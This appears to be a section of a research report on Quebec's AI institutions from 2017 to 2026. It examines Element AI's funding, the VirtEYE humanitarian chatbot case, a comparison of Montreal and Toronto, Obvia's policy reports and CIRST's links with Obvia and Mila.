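Element AI was the best local evidence for the sceptics. In 2017 it raised more than $130 million from companies including Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia. By early 2019 it still hadn't delivered the five successful projects it needed to qualify as a top-level AI supplier to the federal government. In September 2019 it raised another $200 million. This time the Caisse and the Quebec government provided 66% of the money, and McKinsey, the next largest investor, about 9%.

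Colleret and Gingras infer that the state had to step in because the failure of such a prominent company would have discredited its AI policy. They have no document that proves this motive. Still, the change in who was paying does suggest that private investors were losing confidence. In November 2020 the American company ServiceNow agreed to buy Element AI for 230 million dollars, though its estimated value had been over 600 million a year earlier. (The authors don't specify the currency.)

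The authors expected AI as a whole to follow a similar course. They thought the excitement would soon fade and AI would become a useful technology that fell far short of the most optimistic predictions. They had some evidence for this, since Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, and in 2020 there was still a worldwide shortage of them.

That forecast has not held up. By late 2026, general-purpose AI systems could complete long software tasks on their own and were producing new results in mathematics and science. These systems came out of deep learning, and Colleret and Gingras had complained that Quebec was betting everything on that "one horse". Quebec's bet on the technology was a good one, and the comparison with nanotechnology was misleading.

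Their argument about who directs public money doesn't depend on the forecast, however. Boivin's two roles raise the same question whether Mila's research succeeds or fails, because he was advising the government on a grant to an institute he chaired. If anything, the success of AI makes the question more important, since the people who direct the field are directing a more powerful technology. In April 2023, the opposition's innovation spokesperson met Mila's researchers and then called for government transparency and a national public discussion of AI, according to CNW's *Déclaration du porte-parole de l'opposition officielle en matière d'innovation* (2023).

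The argument for spreading the money more widely depends only partly on how well AI works. A technology can succeed while the province that helped pay for it gets little back. Quebec put public money into Element AI, for example, and an American company later bought it.

### A promise from the inside

*Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise* (Dandurand, Claveau and colleagues, 2020) looks more closely than the maps and budgets can at how a promise about AI helps to win a particular grant. The researchers spent 18 months with a team at an international humanitarian organisation that was building VirtEYE (a pseudonym), an online map for emergencies. Florence Millerand, who now directs CIRST, was one of the four authors. CIRST also issued a version as a research note, *AI Like Any Other Technology* (2020), which identifies Guillaume Dandurand as an associate member.

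The VirtEYE team applied for internal funding in September 2017. It wrote in its proposal that AI would take over time-consuming tasks, but gave little detail on how. One humanitarian worker later told the researchers that "stating that we would utilize AI gave us a certain credibility". When the funders asked for clarification, the team promised a chatbot and a tool to search the records of past missions.

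The programmers wanted a chatbot that could hold human-like conversations with contacts in the field. They found the machine-learning version too fragile and built a simple keyword search that, one of them said, "looks a bit smart". The humanitarian workers rejected this version too, because a chatbot would bring in masses of unverified reports that somebody would have to sort during a crisis. They preferred a directory of trusted local contacts whom they could ask for information.

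Dandurand and colleagues explain the misunderstanding by distinguishing contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently with people who do it. The programmers could build chatbots but didn't know enough about emergency work to see why this one would be a nuisance. Dandurand and colleagues treat the search tool as the project's second disappointment. The team hired a consulting firm for it, and that firm had no humanitarian experience either.

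The study covers only one project, and the researchers were helping with it while they studied it. Some of the project's difficulties also came from the limits of the technology at the time. A current language model could easily hold the conversation that the programmers couldn't get to work in 2018, and it might help to sort the reports, but the aid workers would still have to decide whether they wanted the reports.

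Dandurand later edited a collective book on such promises, *Attentes et promesses technoscientifiques*, with Florence Lussier-Lejeune, Daniel Letendre and Marie-Jean Meurs. Letendre had commented on a draft of the Colleret and Gingras note. The editors wrote the introduction with François Claveau, another of the VirtEYE authors (Dandurand, Lussier-Lejeune and colleagues, *Introduction à Attentes et promesses technoscientifiques*, 2022). The VirtEYE team contributed a chapter on AI, *L’humanitaire, l’expertise et les promesses de l’IA* (2022). The book also has a chapter on carbon capture in the Seine valley, *La captation et le stockage du CO2*, which examines how the supposed beneficiaries of a promise change with the person making it.

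### Montreal compared with Toronto

None of these CIRST studies shows whether Montreal was unusual. Marius Senneville-Robert addressed that question in a 2021 master's thesis at the Institut national de la recherche scientifique (INRS), in a programme run jointly with UQAM. *Reconfiguration des liens de collaboration entre acteurs industriels et universitaires* compares Montreal with Toronto, using twelve interviews and a systematic review of newspapers.

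Montreal and Toronto had roughly similar numbers of AI researchers and foreign corporate laboratories. But Toronto's economy was almost twice as large, and in 2018 the city had 210 AI start-ups to Montreal's 120. Companies in Toronto also competed harder for researchers. Mila housed a Samsung laboratory and a start-up incubator on its premises and worked mostly with technology firms. Toronto's Vector Institute trained executives of large companies in other industries.

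Academics led the public debate in Montreal and talked about ethical AI, while the most vocal participants in Toronto were business people who objected to the influence of foreign technology companies. Senneville-Robert attributes this difference partly to personality, since Bengio was more of an organiser than Hinton, and partly to money, since Montreal's researchers had fewer offers from industry and so less reason to drift away from their academic community. One professor at Mila told him that business had brought "rough times" after 2010 but that researchers had kept control.

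Twelve interviews in two cities can't separate the effect of Bengio's character from that of a weaker local economy. Colleret and Gingras interpreted Bengio's 77 links as a sign of a small group that had positioned itself to direct public money. But if the economic explanation is even partly right, some of that concentration may reflect a city with fewer large companies, where the university and the state had to play a larger role.

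The thesis supports the note on Element AI. Several observers thought the company had become too important to Montreal for public investors to let it fail. Senneville-Robert also offers a more practical explanation than hype for the company's troubles. It was trying to develop products, bring its customers up to date technically and influence AI regulation at once. When it told its researchers to focus on things it could sell, many wanted to continue their own research, and they could easily find jobs elsewhere.

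## 2019 to 2026: CIRST members in Obvia and links with Mila

Obvia and CIRST probably have members in common, since they study overlapping subjects, depend on the same funder and draw on several of the same universities. But the CIRST researchers who work most on AI and digital technology do not appear on Obvia's steering committee, among the known leaders of its research themes or in the credits of its 2025 and 2026 status reports. CIRST has a better-documented link to the study of Quebec's AI institutions through a research chair on AI in French, which one of its members co-holds.

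### Obvia's second phase

In October 2023 Obvia announced a second FRQ grant, of $15 million for 2023 to 2028, which doubled its funding. According to Université Laval, Lyse Langlois, Obvia's executive director, planned to support new interdisciplinary teams, early-stage projects and young researchers, and to involve the public more in debates about AI. The economy minister and the chief scientist attended when Obvia presented its programme at HEC Montréal in January 2024. The building was named after Hélène Desmarais, one of the best-connected people in Colleret and Gingras's network. Obvia clearly works close to the people who make Quebec's AI policy, though the venue and guest list are weak evidence of influence.

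Obvia has seven research themes, which it calls axes or hubs: ethics and governance, health, education, work and industry, law and cybersecurity, arts and media, and "digital sobriety", which means limiting the use of technology because of its environmental impact. Obvia's *Community* page lists more than 240 research members. An October 2025 Obvia brief gives more than 290, perhaps because the network had grown or the two counts include different people.

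Obvia's second grant averages $3 million a year. CIRST's FRQ grant is $355,000 a year until 2030, or $2.13 million over six years, according to CIRST's *Bulletin L'expreST* (2024). It was one of 14 successful applications out of 20. Obvia gets about eight and a half times as much a year, but it also has many more members. Divided equally, the money comes to $12,500 for each of Obvia's 240 members and just under $8,900 for each of CIRST's 40 regular members. That gap is fairly modest, and it is smaller still if Obvia has 290 members. Obvia uses some of its money to fund research teams, while CIRST's grant supports the centre itself.

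### What Obvia has told governments

The people who lead Obvia's themes review their fields in an annual report. Vincent Gautrais, Anne-Sophie Hulin and the UQAM computer scientist Sébastien Gambs led the chapter on law in Obvia's *Status Report on the Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology* (2025). They wrote that Quebec had passed few laws on digital technology, and that some recent ethical frameworks were so soft that people had taken them as a refusal to legislate. They were probably not referring to the Montreal Declaration, which Gambs had co-written, since it dates from 2018.

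The main exception they gave was Law 25, Quebec's 2021 privacy law, which covers profiling and automated decisions. Some consider it stricter than European law on points such as privacy impact assessments, but few small and medium-sized companies comply with it.

The law chapter also warns that vague rules let companies choose whichever measure of fairness suits them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 40 of the men and 60 of the women are qualified. A program accepts 40 qualified people from each group. The company can truthfully report that men and women have the same acceptance rate, even though the program rejected a third of the qualified women and none of the qualified men. A rule that required only "fairness" would let the company report the equal acceptance rates and leave out the share of qualified women it rejected.

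Gautrais, Hulin and Gambs were wary of public consultation too. They supported it in principle, but thought governments and companies too often used it to avoid regulation and justify what the market was already doing. Quintal and her co-authors had raised a similar worry about the Declaration in 2018. By 2025 this worry had reached an institution led by Langlois, who had co-written the Declaration.

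Obvia's advice to Ottawa later that year was more supportive of AI. In *Consultation gouvernementale sur les priorités nationales en matière d'intelligence artificielle*, Saba and Langlois (2025) argued that Canada was good at AI research but slow to use the results. Only 12.2% of Canadian businesses reported using AI in the second quarter of 2025. Just 40% of Canadians thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 83% of people in China. Saba and Langlois wanted the government to speed up safe adoption and earn the public's trust, and made seven recommendations, including environmental rules, citizen participation, data protection and disclosure standards.

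Obvia's first recommendation was to bring the social sciences into AI governance and to preserve and develop research capacity in those fields. Obvia would clearly benefit from this. Colleret and Gingras had objected to something similar when people with posts at Mila advised Quebec to fund Mila. Obvia's position is easier to defend, because it was openly responding to a public consultation and did not co-chair the committee drawing up the plan. Still, a government should give its advice slightly less weight because Obvia stood to benefit.

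Obvia's *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), with Tania Saba as scientific director, turned to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the introduction, hype, often from industry, continues to cloud thinking about the effects of AI and how to regulate it. CIRST's researchers had been making that argument since 2020. Yet the ethics chapter highlights a forecast by the consulting firm Gartner that agents could make 15% of companies' daily operational decisions by 2028, up from almost none in 2024. The chapter doesn't explain how Gartner arrived at the figure, a question Colleret and Khelfaoui would probably have asked. The forecast may still be right, since agents have improved very quickly.

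### CIRST's researchers and Obvia

Six CIRST members are the most likely to have a role in Obvia, because their work deals with AI, data or digital change.

| Researcher | Position | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| Florence Millerand | Director of CIRST | Book on data and the public, 2025 |
| Guillaume Latzko-Toth | Professor at Université Laval; co-director of LabCMO, a CIRST communication laboratory | Communication and digital technology |
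| Jonathan Roberge | Professor at INRS | Sociology of AI; chair on AI in French |
| François Claveau | Director of CIRST's digital unit, BIN | Computational methods; co-author of the VirtEYE study |
| Catherine Beaudry | Professor at Polytechnique Montréal | Innovation; digital maturity of small manufacturers |
| Marie-Jean Meurs | Computer scientist at UQAM | Machine learning; coordinator of the HumanIA group |

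The 2025 and 2026 status reports credit the leads of each theme and their collaborators, and none of the six is among them. The six are also not among the new leaders Obvia has announced or on its steering committee for 2024 to 2028. This evidence gives no basis for attributing any Obvia project or findings to them.

The six may still be involved in Obvia, because a researcher could be an ordinary member or receive a project grant without leading a theme or writing for a report. Latzko-Toth works at the university that leads Obvia, and Beaudry's subject is close to Obvia's theme on work and industry. In 2026 she and four colleagues published a model for assessing the digital maturity of small and medium-sized manufacturers, according to CIRST's publication list. Either researcher could plausibly be listed in Obvia's directory. CIRST should be able to confirm whether the six are involved,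 because its statutes require regular members to tell the centre about new grants and appointments.

CIRST itself is not one of the 23 members that Obvia lists. All of them are universities or colleges, so a research centre would not normally be among them. Obvia also works with outside partners, but it has no known agreement with CIRST. In its 2026 overview, CIRST names a different partner, the international francophone network on scientific advice.

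The universities overlap much more. An older CIRST page names six universities that recognise the centre as a research unit. Five of them (Université de Montréal, Laval, Polytechnique, Sherbrooke and TÉLUQ) are members of Obvia. The sixth is UQAM, where CIRST is based. UQAM also had no seat on COGIA and no part in founding Mila, so its absence from Obvia's member list looks like part of a pattern.

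UQAM's researchers are nevertheless active in Obvia. Obvia appointed Gambs co-lead of its law theme. The 2026 report presents tools for responsible AI by members of the network, including statistical software by Arthur Charpentier of UQAM that detects and reduces algorithmic bias. Professors can therefore take part even if their institution isn't on the list, so a UQAM professor's presence at Obvia is poor evidence of a link with CIRST.

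The closest organisational overlap may be among university managers. Obvia's steering committee includes the research vice-rectors of Laval, Université de Montréal and Sherbrooke. They or their delegates also sit on CIRST's committee of partner universities if their institutions are still partners, which is unclear because CIRST removed the list of partners from its statutes in December 2023. One of the three is Marie-Josée Hébert of Université de Montréal. As with her seat on COGIA, sharing an official does not amount to a joint project.

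### The chair on AI in French

In June 2024 the Quebec government and the FRQ announced a research chair on francophone AI and digital technology, held by Roberge and Destiny Tchéhouali, a professor at UQAM. Madoyan (2024) explained in *Jonathan Roberge to Head Research Chair in French-language AI and Digital Technologies* that the chair came from a provincial programme on the French language. That programme created three chairs with two holders each. The Gouvernement du Québec's *Programme des chaires de recherche du Québec* lists the holders. Three of the six were CIRST members. Vincent Larivière and Meurs share a chair on helping people find scientific work in French.

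CIRST's June 2024 bulletin lists Roberge as a member but does not mention Tchéhouali, so the chair's connection with CIRST seems to be through Roberge. CIRST now counts the chair as one of its seven. Chaire IANF's *Offre de financement post-doctoral* (2024) puts the chair's funding at $1.88 million over five years, or $376,000 a year, slightly more than CIRST's own annual grant from the FRQ.

The chair has three priorities, according to Academica's *INRS, UQÀM co-lead chair in Francophone AI, digital technology*. One is the "discoverability" of French-language culture, meaning how easily people come across it online. For example, a streaming service may carry a Quebec film, but few people will watch it if the service almost always recommends films in English. Another is public policy on AI and digital technology in French.

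The remaining priority is Quebec's AI ecosystem, the network of laboratories, companies and funders in which Mila and Obvia are prominent. The chair has much more money and time to continue the research that Colleret and Gingras began. Researchers could examine, for instance, whether the same few people still sit on most of the boards, or how much Quebec's companies have gained from Mila's research. The chair's announcements do not yet include any results on these questions.

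Roberge was a natural choice for this work because he had already won a grant to study the sociology of AI. INRS's *Une importante subvention de recherche en sociologie de l'intelligence artificielle* quotes him on how little people knew about the effects of facial recognition or of AI on jobs. But the chair is also supposed to use AI to widen access to French-language media, so its holders have a stake in the technology as well as a duty to study it. On the chair's INRS page, they present being able to develop AI that reflects a distinct language and culture as a matter of sovereignty. This is a reasonable argument for public investment, but it also resembles the claims that CIRST researchers study as technoscientific promises.

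The chair has already taken its concerns to politicians. It organised Cultur'IA, a forum on AI and culture, just before a conference of culture ministers from French-speaking countries. INRS reported that nearly 80 people took part.

The FRQ funds the chair, CIRST and Obvia, so the chair's holders will be studying a system that includes their own funder. This needn't stop them from speaking publicly about it. In spring 2024, Claveau and Larivière published a letter about a bill to reorganise the FRQ, and several CIRST members signed another about the chief scientist's new role. Colleret and Gingras also criticised Quebec's AI spending while working at a centre the FRQ supported, though most of the money they criticised came from other sources. A critical study of Obvia, which the FRQ created, would be a harder test of whether researchers can criticise their funder.

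### AI in CIRST's own programme

CIRST has no research axis devoted to AI. Its programme for 2024 to 2030 has four axes: expertise and scientific advice, the measurement and circulation of research, innovation, and the disciplines and institutions of knowledge. Digital change and the transformation of universities are themes across all four. A study of who advises governments on AI would fit the expertise axis, and a study of the promises made about AI would fit the innovation axis.

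CIRST's May 2024 bulletin gives some idea of the range. It announced a talk on how large language models produce moderate-sounding discourse, a chapter on the use of AI by boards of directors, an interview with Roberge about how Quebec's educational institutions were reacting to generative AI, and doctoral student Lahcen Fatah's proposals for better provincial regulation. These are scattered projects by individuals. Obvia has a lead for each theme and an annual report, so it is much better organised to give a government a single answer.

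One advantage of CIRST's approach is that it need not start with AI. *Les publics de données* (2025), a collection Millerand edited with Delias and Millette, is about "datafication", the process of turning more and more of social life into data. Its case studies from Quebec, the rest of Canada, France and Australia cover topics such as cities' open data, health apps and activism. The book discusses what a "data public" is and how datafication affects inequality and minority groups.

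Suppose a city publishes the complaints it receives about potholes and then repairs the streets with the most complaints. Streets where residents know how to file a complaint get repaired first, while a neighbourhood where few people complain may have worse roads and still wait longer. An AI system that ranked the repairs could make the problem worse, but the inequality would already be in the data. Critical data studies, the book's field, can raise this kind of problem before anyone buys an AI system.

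### Direct and indirect links with Mila

There is no known direct link between CIRST and Mila for 2019 to 2026, such as a shared member, a joint project or an agreement.

Meurs is the most likely candidate for a personal link with Mila, because she develops machine-learning methods herself and also coordinates HumanIA, a group that studies AI from the perspective of the humanities and other disciplines. CIRST's *Marie-Jean Meurs*, a profile last updated in January 2020, gives her affiliations as UQAM, one of its laboratories and two units at Concordia University. UQAM's Research Center in Artificial Intelligence also lists her, but neither page mentions Mila. Working in the same field as Mila's researchers is not in itself a link, though she could have joined Mila since the profile was updated.

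Obvia and Mila are directly linked as partners in the Expert Centre in AI and Education, along with IVADO. Quebec's education ministry set up the centre to help public schools develop and use AI responsibly. The centre's page on the Obvia website lists seven researchers and a coordinator, none of whom is among the six CIRST members. One of the seven researchers, Simon Collin, is a professor at UQAM.

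This links CIRST to Mila at most indirectly, through a CIRST member who also belonged to Obvia, then through Obvia and the expert centre. There is no evidence that any of the six researchers was such a member. A link through Collin would be between Mila and UQAM. Links this indirect connect almost everyone in Montreal's universities, so they are very weak evidence of who works with whom.

These institutions exchange ideas more easily than they exchange people. The 2025 status report credits an international report on AI safety, led by Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, with stimulating debate, but notes that experts were divided over it. The 2026 report discusses "Scientist AI", a system proposed by Bengio and colleagues that would explain the world without acting on it. The system would state how uncertain its answers were and could help monitor riskier AI agents. The report's ethics chapter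 then asks whether governments should consider moratoriums on some agents or limits on their capabilities, and who should take part in the decision. Obvia's social scientists and Bengio are now worried about some of the same risks, and CIRST's researchers have a good deal to contribute on the question of who should take part.
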